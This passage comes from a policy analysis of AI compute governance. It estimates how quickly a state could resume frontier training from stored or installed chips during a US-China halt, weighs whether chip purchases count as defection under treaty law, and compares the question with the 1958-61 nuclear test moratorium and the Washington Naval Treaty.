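| 600,000 chips running existing models as one cluster | Switch to training and test | 19 days plus start-up |
| 600,000 chips in storage, building finished and powered | Install, connect and test | 5 to 6 months |
| 600,000 chips in storage, no data centre | Construct, install, connect and test | 14 to 25 months, possibly longer |

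The last row combines a 19-day run with either the 13 months at Abilene or the 24-month American estimate. The low end is optimistic because Abilene's first phase had only a quarter of the necessary power.

For stored chips, nearly all of the delay is installation. Even when a powered building is waiting, the training run accounts for only 19 of about 169 days. The other side would therefore have months of warning if the chips started in a warehouse, but might have less than three weeks if they were already running in a data centre. This is true even though a warehouse full of idle chips looks more like preparation for a breakout than a busy data centre that answers users' questions. A party that wanted to reassure its rival without giving up its chips could move them from the data centre to the warehouse.

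### What further purchases change

The next table shows how breakout time depends on the size of the stock, assuming 50% utilisation throughout and 150 days to install stored chips, however many there are.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10^27 FLOP, chips installed | 10^27 FLOP, chips stored | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 8.6 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 117 days | 267 days | 8.6 × 10^26 |
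| 600,000 | 19 days | 169 days | 5.1 × 10^27 |
| 1,200,000 | 10 days | 160 days | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| 2,400,000 | 5 days | 155 days | 2.1 × 10^28 |

For a party with few chips, buying more shortens the warning a lot. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 stored chips cuts it from more than three and a half years to about nine months. For a party that already has 600,000, another 600,000 cuts less than ten days from the 169-day warning. Even that overstates the reduction, because the extra chips would need another 600 megawatts and probably more time to install. The second 600,000 mainly allows a run twice as large in the same time. A rival that watches a large stock grow should therefore worry less about losing warning than about the size of the model a breakout would produce.

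Purchases matter somewhat more if a breakout is a long research effort rather than one run. In Gan's example, computing power grows 16-fold over two years, but the follower's catch-up time falls by only about half, because research speeds up less than computing power does and part of the follower's progress comes from copying. The balance of computing power between the two countries also has a large effect. A follower that starts six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

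### Scrapping chips and factories

Scher and colleagues raise an objection to their own draft agreement. Because it lets AI chips continue to exist, a country that broke it might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, such a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure, giving others much longer to intervene.

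A decade is plausible for a country that has to rebuild the whole industry. According to *AI breakout time*, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It produces about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each, and one German company, Carl Zeiss, makes the optics. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. The ten-year estimate depends on closing the factories as well as scrapping the chips. Epoch AI's lead times suggest about two years for a major upgrade to an existing factory and one to three years for a large data centre. A country that kept its factories could therefore be training again in perhaps three to five years.

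The United States and China could not close this industry alone, since most of the critical firms are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China would also have to shut down its own chip makers. People everywhere would lose the AI services they use.

A milder version would only stop new production. *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It's annotated draft treaty, which follows the same plan as Scher and colleagues' agreement, considers banning AI chip production if monitoring factories and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. The ban would sacrifice whatever those chips could have done outside AI research. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a stop would be feasible as a last resort because there are so few factories. But it would leave in place the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and a party that already had 600,000 chips could still finish the 19-day run.

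Some advocates of a slowdown want more chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* comes from one of the people behind Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. It argues that AI should keep improving slowly during a slowdown so that it can help with safety research. It also argues that this progress should come from more computing power, because better algorithms leak to secret projects, whereas governments can guard chips physically. Extra chips also let developers choose safer training methods that use computing power less efficiently.

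The same post acknowledges the overhang this would create and calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". A colleague of its author puts the chance of a breakdown or serious deterioration within ten years at about 50%. The proposed remedy is to place new chips where their owner can't keep them after a breakdown. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. These sites would be too close to the rival to defend, so each country would destroy its data centres on leaving. Both would then fall back on the smaller stocks they had agreed to keep in cold storage.

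Scrapping would then happen only if the deal failed, and nobody would have to give up AI beforehand. Given the installation times above, cold storage would also give each side months of warning before the other could use its remaining chips. The scheme depends on Mongolia and Canada agreeing to host the data centres, and on both owners destroying them in the middle of a crisis, even though they are worth many billions of dollars.

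How much is worth giving up to avoid a short breakout time depends on the risk one expects without a deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if a race to superintelligence is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. If the risk is only 10%, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept AI from improving itself explosively, the additional chips could make things much worse. MIRI's researchers are close to the pessimistic end, so they have less reason than most people to fear a faster race after a halt collapses, but they still have strong reason to want time to prevent the collapse.

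### Whether enforcement could be fast enough

Scher and colleagues answer their own objection by saying that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement should be enough to stop "rogue states" from building superintelligence even while AI chips exist. They call keeping the chips a compromise that preserves the safe use of current models.

For the rogue states mentioned, the breakout times mostly support the argument that the coalition could respond in time. A small country with 10,000 chips would need more than three years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, long enough for sanctions and even several rounds of failed diplomacy. The same country could pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about 28 hours, but the coalition would have time to act before the run got much further.

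The reply is much weaker if the violator is the United States or China. Detection might be quick. The draft gives inspectors continuing access to the chips, and *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that intelligence agencies could locate large data centres in days or weeks even without existing declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most verification techniques still needed years of research, but that physical inspection could often replace them. It also found that outside signs such as power use made it difficult to tell training from inference when a well-resourced state was trying to mislead inspectors. If detection took a week, the other side would have 12 days left before the 19-day run ended.

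Few of the draft's responses work within 12 days. They begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and go on to unspecified ways of disrupting the project. Under *Article IV* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, the oversight body can order a pause in training, and a party that discovers a banned run must report it and stop it. This helps if a company breaks the rules against its government's wishes, but not if the government itself has decided to break them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a monitored facility can cut the power to every chip from a single point, but in a breakout the operator would answer to the violating government. Short of physical attack or sabotage, the other power could do little to stop the run, and it might well hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country over a breach it had known about for less than two weeks.

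The reply is more convincing when the chips are in storage. Inspectors can check that chips are switched off far more easily than they can check what running chips are doing. The other side would then have five months or more to respond, and sanctions might begin to hurt before training started.

Changes to the network could give inference clusters some of the same margin. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text of answers but not the much larger flow of data that training needs. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. An owner who wanted to train would first have to replace the network. That should take less time than a full installation, because the racks and power would already be there, but it would lengthen a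 warning that would otherwise last only as long as the training run.

The other power could also respond by restarting its own training. If its chips were installed too, it could do this about as fast as the violator, so a short breakout time on both sides might still discourage a breach. In Gan's example, a secret advance stops being worthwhile once the rival has about a 32% chance of discovering it in time. But at that threshold the follower is only indifferent between cheating and complying, and if it cheated, it would succeed about 68% of the time. A government that mainly wants to avoid falling behind might accept that risk, but it is far too high for anyone who believes, as MIRI's researchers do, that one successful breakout could kill everyone.

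## Defection or permitted preparation: the standards and the arguments

A government that sees its rival buying chips during a halt has to decide whether to keep complying. The purchases might be defection, meaning conduct that breaks the terms of the halt or defeats its purpose and so releases the other side. They might also be permitted preparation, which the terms allow even though it makes a later resumption faster. Mistaking preparation for defection ends a halt that was working, while the opposite mistake may leave the government only weeks to respond to a breakout.

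### Acquiring, holding, installing and using chips

The phrase "buying chips" conflates four acts. A party acquires a chip by ordering it, paying for it and taking delivery. It holds the chip for as long as it owns or controls it, installs it by connecting it to power and other chips, and uses it by running computations on it. Months can pass between one act and the next. In November 2026, The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing's Import Curbs* cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses while buyers waited for Beijing's permission to bring them to the mainland. If a halt had started that month, a ban on new orders would have come too late for these chips and a ban on large training runs would not yet have affected them, so only a rule on holding or installing chips would have applied.

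A training ceiling covers only the use of chips, while the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also covers buying, storing and installing them. Parties would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body. They would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in declared facilities that are open to inspection. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed in such a facility, and would then continuously monitor their use.

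Installing stored chips also harms the other side more than holding them does, because it removes most of that side's warning of a breakout. A halt that restricted installing chips but not holding them would preserve most of that warning and still let the stockpile grow.

### Letter, effect and intent

Under a literal reading of the terms, a purchase is a breach only if a clause forbids it. If the halt only sets a training ceiling, buying 600,000 new chips breaks no rule. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the purchase is legal as long as the buyer reports it. The draft also has a general clause against activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. But "as described in this Agreement" refers back to the specific articles, so a buyer who had followed those would probably not have broken the general clause either.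 The main strength of this literal standard is that both sides can predict what counts as a breach, but it also lets a party do anything the negotiators failed to think of.

Under an effects standard, a purchase is a breach if it makes the other side materially less safe. The same 600,000 chips would increase the stock that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by about half, but that of the American cloud companies by less than 4%. A standard based on relative growth would therefore forbid the purchase to China and allow it to the United States, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept. An effects standard is also hard to confine to chips. An empty data centre with a power connection can shorten a breakout by a year or more, whereas stored chips without a building save little time. A government that applied the standard consistently would also have to object to new power stations in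 the rival country, and perhaps to improvements in the rival's training methods.

Under an intent standard, a purchase is a breach if the buyer plans to train above the ceiling or to profit from the collapse of the halt. Intent is hard to prove. The AZB also cites a July report in The Information, a technology publication, that officials in Beijing had told several large Chinese AI companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, with approval, but should favour Chinese processors for inference. During a halt, an instruction like this would be strong evidence of a plan to train. An idle stock is much weaker evidence. The chips in Hong Kong were in storage because Beijing was wary of relying on American technology, but an observer who knew only that 600,000 chips were stored there might have suspected a breakout.

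Scher and colleagues avoid this problem for training by presuming that any unauthorised AI development above the draft's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's real aim. The draft has no such presumption for chips, though negotiators could add one for chips that a party fails to declare.

Governments already argue about the letter and the spirit of their understandings on chips. In November 2026, during a trade truce with China, the United States introduced new rules to limit Chinese access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two countries' leaders, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, applied an effect standard, saying that China's response would depend on how the American measures affected its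 interests, especially those of its companies. China still extended the suspension of its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, so a government can accuse its rival of breaking the spirit of a deal and keep its own side of it. A halt would strain this patience more, because a government that waited too long could lose much more than trade.

### The case for defection

The argument that buying chips amounts to defection has three premises: a halt is meant to stop either side from gaining on the other, more chips produce such a gain, and a party that intends to keep the halt does not need them. If all three are true, a party that keeps buying is seeking the advantage the halt was meant to prevent.

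Whether a halt is meant to stop either side from improving its relative position depends on why the parties agreed to it. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, and they list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. A purchase that only narrowed the gap would not defeat the purpose of their agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI progress rather than stopping it. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, so he wants to keep that lead "as large as possible". A government that entered a halt with this view would think a rival had defeated the halt's purpose by catching up, even if nobody trained anything. The parties could avoid a later dispute by stating in the agreement whether they mean to preserve the balance between them.

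Even in a halt meant to preserve the balance, buying chips might serve as insurance against the other side's breach. If one party secretly resumes training, the other can catch up only if it has chips of its own. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, acknowledges that states with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that anyone can stop a violator. The team describes this as a danger to the agreement, but a cautious government might take it as a reason to own the hardware.

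The premise that more chips bring a gain has the best support. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes the contest for AI leadership as largely a race for computing power and argues that an advantage in chips compounds, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls on China, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors, and was not discussing a halt. If a halt restricted research as well as training, as Scher and colleagues propose, much of the compounding would stop, but the buyer could still train a larger model once the halt ended or broke down.

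Chips that replace failed ones bring no such gain, but nobody can say exactly how many chips a party needs to replace. If chips last three years on average and their ages are evenly spread, Chinese companies would have to replace about 390,000 of their 1.16 million H100-equivalents a year. If chips last six years, the number would be about 190,000. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cover one and a half to three years of replacements. Actual needs would be lower at first, because most of the stock is new. Given this uncertainty, a party that wanted to expand could claim a short lifespan and keep the old chips running. Scher and colleagues' draft closes this loophole by counting a broken or discarded chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

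The weakest premise of the defection argument is that a party that intends to keep the halt needs no more chips. Inference could keep growing, and the chips freed from training would meet the extra demand only for a while, perhaps about four months at recent growth rates. Supporters of the argument could reply that a buyer who only wanted to serve users would not need the best chips. Jia Zijian, founder of the education technology company Inspired AI, told AFP that very few companies building AI applications train their own models, and that even those that do have no need of very high-end computing power, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. This suggests that a rush for the most advanced chips would need some other explanation. But he was describing companies that build on other people's models. Companies that run large models for hundreds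 of millions of users have a commercial reason to want the newest chips, which produce more answers from the same electricity and floor space.

Buyers may also be stockpiling in case their suppliers cut them off. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have built up large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, which should soften the effect of the new American rules, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Smaller Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have much worse prospects. Chinese companies have thus learned that stockpiles help protect them from export controls, and they would have the same reason to keep them during a halt if American controls stayed in force. Washington could not fairly treat that stockpiling as proof of bad faith, since its own policy would have given companies an ordinary reason for it.

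The defection argument therefore fails as a general rule but holds for some purchases. It is strongest when a party buys far more training chips than it could need for replacement and inference, and when the halt was meant to preserve a balance between the parties. A party facing export controls has an innocent explanation for more of its purchases than a party that can buy chips whenever it likes.

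### The case for preparation

The premises of the opposing argument are that a halt allows what it does not forbid, that chips have many uses besides training, and that each side is entitled to insure itself against the other's breach.

International law gives some support to the idea that states may do what they have not agreed to give up. In the 1927 Lotus case between France and Turkey, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Negotiators who wanted to ban chip purchases could write the ban into the text. Scher and colleagues considered whether to do so and instead gave sales of AI chips between the parties a presumption of approval, because a chip stays useful for only a few years and a sale therefore has a fairly short-term effect on what a country can train. Supporters of Plan A go further and would welcome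 more chips.

The reply from treaty law is that a party also owes the other side good faith. The rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, although it accepts much of it as customary law, while China joined in 1997. Three of its articles bear on chip purchases:

- Article 18 applies after a state has signed a treaty but before the treaty takes effect. The state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.
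- Article 26 obliges the parties to perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force.
- Article 31 tells them to interpret its words in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose.

Even with these duties, a party that kept buying chips could probably defend itself in law if the halt contained only a training ceiling, though its rival might feel cheated. Under Article 31, a party could read "training run" broadly enough to include a run that its rival had split into ten pieces, but no ordinary meaning of the phrase covers buying a chip. Article 26 requires a party to carry out its existing obligations in good faith. The International Court of Justice held in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith does not create obligations that would not otherwise exist.

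A breach must also be serious to release the other side. Under Article 60 of the convention, one party to a bilateral treaty may end or suspend it in response to a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Reporting a chip shipment two days late would hardly qualify, but hiding a large stock of chips probably would under Scher and colleagues' draft because, according to its preamble, the agreement's stability depends on the parties' ability to verify compliance.

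Article 18 may matter more to chip buyers than the duty to perform in good faith, because a long wait between signature and entry into force gives both sides a chance to stock up. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year grows almost 60% in six months. A sudden surge of orders after signature would be hard to reconcile with the article, but a buyer who continued at the old rate could deny having "defeated" anything. The article does not apply before signature, so a party could buy as much as it liked during negotiations. These duties arise only under a legally binding treaty, so none would apply directly if Washington and Beijing announced a halt in a joint statement of political intent.

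Scher and colleagues' draft also removes much of the reward for lawful preparation. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says that a state withdrawing from the agreement would have to help neutralise its large chip clusters over the next 12 months. A party that obeyed this rule could not withdraw and then train on the chips it had bought. It could benefit from them only if all parties agreed to lift the restrictions, or if it broke the withdrawal rule as well.

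Chips have many uses, which helps a buyer answer an accusation of bad intent but does little to answer a complaint about the purchase's effect. Even if the buyer honestly wants the chips for inference, its rival loses as much warning as it would if the buyer were lying, because the buyer could still switch the chips to training.

The right to insure oneself raises a problem that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. A state that takes steps to protect itself can make another state less safe. If the other state responds in kind, both spend more and neither is any safer.

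A simple calculation shows when mutual insurance turns into a race. Suppose one power feels safe only if its chip stock is at least *a* times its rival's, and the rival feels safe only if its own stock is at least *b* times the first power's. Both can be satisfied only if

*a* × *b* ≤ 1

If each side is content with 80% of the other's stock, the product of the two ratios is 0.64 and both can stop buying. If each wants 10% more than the other has, the product is 1.21 and no pair of stocks satisfies both. Starting from 100 chips each, one side would go to 110, the other to 121, the first to about 133, and so on for as long as they could afford it.

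The same arithmetic applies when one side is far ahead. If the United States wanted to keep a lead of five to one, the Chinese government would have to accept a stock no larger than 20% of the American one. On ChinaTalk's broad count for China, the American lead is about 5.7 to one. If Chinese buyers bought another 600,000 H200s, the lead would fall to 4.7, and the United States would need about a million more chips to get back to five. A purchase that the Chinese buyers regarded as insurance would therefore give American companies a reason to buy even more.

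Nobody seems to know what *a* is for the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the country would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. Qian got no clear answer, and concluded from existing policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". If that is right, *a* has no upper limit and no Chinese stock is small enough. Qian also argues that the anxiety is partly psychological, because many Americans continued to believe that China was catching up even though evaluations consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. An accurate count of chips might therefore reassure fewer people than the calculation implies.

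A government can protect itself against a rival's breach through inspections that would detect a secret training run early, instead of by stockpiling chips, and inspections do not threaten the rival. A government that refuses inspections and buys chips for its safety has chosen the protection that does more harm to the other side.

### Purchases that a party declares and lets others monitor

Scher and colleagues take a middle position, in which a party may buy chips if it reports them and lets inspectors monitor their use. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on creating superintelligent AI, also focuses on oversight. It proposes that governments list every company and data centre with AI chips, and that chips carry software that stops them after a set amount of use unless the owner has a licence. Customs data could reveal unusual imports.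 PauseAI does not call for a ban on buying chips.

Under rules of this kind, a party defects by hiding or misusing chips. These rules are easier to police than rules about purposes, because an inspector can check the chips in a warehouse against a list but cannot inspect a government's plans. They also let companies keep serving their users and replacing old equipment.

Declaring chips does not stop the stock from growing. A rival can know the exact size and location of a million new chips and still have little time to react if the owner switches them to training. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the agreement's Executive Council limit the number of AI chips produced each year. The limits would allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion" but prevent stockpiling that would shorten the time to a breakout.

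The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. Either power could therefore veto a limit on its own purchases, and without a limit, declared purchases of any size would remain legal. The two powers would have to agree on the limit when they signed, before one of them had a reason to block it. Because of the consensus rule, no neutral body could declare a large purchase to be defection. Each power would judge the other, and a judgment would last only if both could tolerate it.

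### Six cases

A useful test of any verdict on chip purchases is whether the government issuing it would accept the same rule for its own companies. Much of the current debate fails this test. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports restrictions on the advanced chips and chip-making equipment that China can buy, while American companies would go on buying both. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development "through technological barriers", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but Beijing still seems unlikely to sign a halt on those terms.

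The table applies the three standards to six cases. It uses Scher and colleagues' draft for the letter of the terms, because a halt with only a training ceiling would allow all six.

| Case | Letter of the draft | Effect on the rival | Likely intent | Would the rival accept the rule for its own companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order placed before the halt, delivered during it | Legal with notice and approval | Harmful if large compared with the buyer's stock | Innocent, unless orders surged during negotiations | Yes, with an agreed cut-off date |
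| Like-for-like replacement | Legal | None, if the owner destroys the old chips and the new ones are no faster | Innocent | Yes |
| Declared, sealed storage | Legal, unless a production limit prevents it | Months of warning remain, but a later run could be larger | Unclear | Probably, if both sides may store chips |
| Undeclared storage | Breach above 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Harmful, because the rival cannot estimate its warning | Suspect | Yes, if it trusts the inspectors |
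| Chips suited mainly to inference | Legal if declared | Small for a few chips, large for a million | Probably innocent | Yes |
| Stocks of memory or chip-making machines | Memory: monitored production. Machines: both powers must consent to transfers | Slow but long-lasting | Unclear | Doubtful for machines |

*An order placed before the halt* could be very large. If deliveries continued at the 2025 pace for six months after a halt began, they would add about 6.5 million H100-equivalents, about a third of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Most would go to American companies, so the United States would lose the most from a ban on these deliveries and would be unlikely to accept one. Chinese companies have large orders too. The AZB relays an October Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply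 with export rules but are less powerful than its best chips. Both sides could probably accept deliveries on existing orders if the cut-off date fell before the negotiations became public. A later date would favor whichever side heard about the negotiations first.

*Like-for-like replacement* is harmless only if the parties measure it in computing speed. At the 30% yearly gain in cost-effectiveness that Epoch AI estimates, a company that spends the same amount after three years gets about 2.2 times the computing power. A rule that allowed one new chip for each old one would permit a similar increase if newer chips were also faster. The parties would have to count in H100-equivalents and require the owner to destroy the old chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects countries outside the agreement to lose their usable chips gradually, because chips wear out and the members would refuse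 to sell them new ones. Members that replaced their own chips would keep the ability to break out for as long as the halt lasted.

*Declared, sealed storage* divides the standards more than any other case. Buying chips to store them looks like preparation, since a stored chip serves no users, but storage also gives the rival the most warning. Scher and colleagues' draft would require owners to switch chips off if inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing. It would also let the council limit production to prevent stockpiling, so the objection is to the growth of the stock rather than to storage itself. A party that bought a million chips and sealed them would be less threatening for the next five months than one that installed them, and more threatening after that than one that had bought none. The verdict should therefore depend on quantity, which only the effect standard, of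 the three, takes into account without a specific clause.

*Undeclared storage* is the clearest breach in the list, though even here the motive may be defensive. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a limited number of known places partly so that other parties could disable them if a violation persisted. A government that expected an attack might hide some of its chips for the same reason it hides missiles. But its rival cannot tell a hidden reserve from a hidden training project and has to assume it is the latter. The parties to a halt could reduce the temptation to hide chips by promising not to attack declared sites while inspectors were satisfied with them. Without such a promise, each side might keep a hidden stock while publicly condemning the practice.

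*Chips suited mainly to inference* look innocent in small numbers, but large numbers could also be used for training. If one owner could link all the H20s in ChinaTalk's tally into a single cluster at 50% utilisation, they would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 52 days. Scher and colleagues guard against this with a second threshold, for memory, which also puts a group of chips under inspection if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes in total, the same as 16 H100s. An H20 has 96 gigabytes, so 14 of them exceed the memory threshold, whereas it would take more than a hundred to exceed the speed threshold. Slow links between the chips would make it safer to judge them innocent.

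*Memory and chip-making machines* are not included in a count of finished chips, so a party could meet a strict limit on AI chips and still prepare for a breakout. Memory matters most to China. Qian says the supply of advanced chips and memory limits the country's computing power. Its main memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing an older generation of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of the output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. China could therefore turn a stock of imported memory into AI chips as fast as its factories could make the processors. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor the production of this memory, but their draft sets no specific limit on how much of it a party may store.

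The proposed rules are stricter about chip-making machines, because a factory can produce chips for many years and a country could join the agreement, build up its chip industry and then withdraw. Every transfer of these machines, even within one country, would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. A company building a chip factory in Arizona would therefore need Beijing's approval for each machine, and one building in Shanghai would need Washington's. Chinese chip makers already face something close to this, because the United States and its allies control exports of the best machines. American companies have never needed Beijing's approval, and Washington would have to accept that requirement if it wanted to call Chinese purchases of these machines defection.

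## How arms agreements have treated stockpiles and preparation

In earlier arms agreements, too, a government that gave up an activity might still want the means to resume it, and its rival had to decide whether to accept that. Negotiators can limit the activity, the stock of equipment used for it, or preparations for restarting it. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 limited only the activity, so it is the closest parallel to a halt that only sets a training ceiling.

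### A test moratorium that allowed preparation

The nuclear testing moratorium began with an American offer. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) recalled promising to withhold tests for one year from the start of talks on a ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union stopped testing a few days later. Neither side signed a treaty, admitted inspectors or promised not to prepare new tests. The American promise expired at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared that the United States was free to resume testing, would announce any resumption in advance, and would continue its weapons research in the meantime.

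American preparations continued too. *Public Announcement of EPG Phase-Down* (Bankhardt, 1959) is a draft statement for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the test sites. It described the Pacific and Nevada sites as on stand-by, so that the Soviet Union could not get ahead by testing first. About 400 contractors would look after the Pacific site, where the commission had mothballed the equipment. In Nevada, workers had continued to dig some holes and tunnels so that underground tests could resume within a few months of a decision.

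The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, but the White House was still drafting its response that evening. The first test came on 1 September, and more than 40 followed within two months. A US intelligence estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), dated the decision to late July, when Soviet crews had already been preparing the sites for many months. The estimate gave both military and political reasons for the decision, chiefly the development of missile defences and the Berlin crisis.

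The American response depended on what the United States had kept ready. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. Atmospheric tests, for which the country was much less prepared, could not start until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones. In his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy conceded that the Soviet series had not by itself produced nuclear superiority, but he was more worried about the data it had yielded for the next series.

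In *Letter from Seaborg to Rusk* (1961), Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the Soviet Union could accept an uncontrolled moratorium and be fully prepared whenever it chose to end it, while an open society had to limit its preparations. He had a point about secrecy, but the United States was also making preparations. A week before the Soviet announcement, he had proposed in *Memorandum from Seaborg to the File* telling the public that the country was preparing to test.

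In November 1961, senior US officials discussed whether a treaty could forbid preparations for nuclear tests. According to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had been organising the logistics since the spring and vigorously designing weapons since 1958. Seaborg's main worry about a test ban was that it would not stop the Soviet Union from preparing another series. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked whether the treaty could cover this, but the participants saw nothing to add to it. When one of them suggested that the United States prepare as well, Bundy agreed with Seaborg that a country would find it difficult to prepare for something it had promised by treaty not to do.

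The moratorium stopped known nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union for 34 months, though Seaborg pointed out that nobody could rule out secret ones. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again accept an uninspected moratorium. He also rejected keeping the laboratories permanently ready, because top scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never take place.

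### Readiness under the later test bans

The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, assured doubtful senators that the United States would stay ready to resume the banned kinds of test, expand its detection of violations and maintain strong weapons laboratories. In *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a record of the Senate debate, a supporter of the treaty lists the same measures as ways to keep American superiority.

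The treaty allowed underground tests, which probably explains much of the change. Scientists who would have gradually left during a complete ban still had work that used the same skills. A halt that allowed inference would similarly let AI engineers keep using their skills, because they would go on running large clusters. Both sides would then stay fairly ready to resume training without needing a special programme to do so.

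Neither superpower tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls this a significant public health success. But it notes that the treaty made underground tests routine, which helped the superpowers develop new weapons.

Negotiators returned to preparation in the talks that produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Germany and Sweden wanted to prohibit "preparing to test", according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report by ACRONYM, a British disarmament institute. The final text bans only explosions. The United States announced in 1995 that it would keep a "basic capability" to resume testing, and its ambassador told the conference that this required no change to the treaty.

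A stricter ban would have had to separate weapons work from ordinary science. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined this problem for experiments that use lasers or particle beams to fuse tiny amounts of fuel. These experiments help weapons designers keep their expertise, but they also serve research on fusion power, and no technical measurement separates the two uses. SIPRI thought a ban on the experiments was unlikely and a ban on computer simulations "simply untenable", and warned that drawing the line too strictly could prevent any treaty.

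SIPRI also describes an older rule that did cover preparation. Under the accepted interpretation of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons may not carry out preparatory experiments intended to acquire them. When a manufacturing activity is ambiguous, its purpose decides whether it is allowed. This rule applies to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, but the United States and China would both enter a halt with advanced models and the chips to train better ones, so neither could easily show that its next purchase had a purely civilian purpose. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

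### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval treaty of 1922 limited stocks directly. It capped the total weight of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five powers scrapped dozens of ships, some of them still under construction, and agreed, with a few exceptions, to start no new battleships for ten years. After that, a navy could replace a ship 20 years after it was completed, and the new ship could weigh at most 35,000 tons. A 1930 treaty signed in London extended the pause in building to the end of 1936.

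The ratio was the hardest part to settle. Japan's naval staff wanted 70% of American tonnage, while the United States insisted on a ratio of ten to six. In the terms used earlier for chip stocks, *a* was 1.67 and *b* was 0.7. Their product is 1.17, which is above 1, so no pair of fleets could have satisfied both countries. The parties settled this dispute over stocks by restricting preparations for using them. Japan accepted 60% after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for either fleet to fight near Japan.

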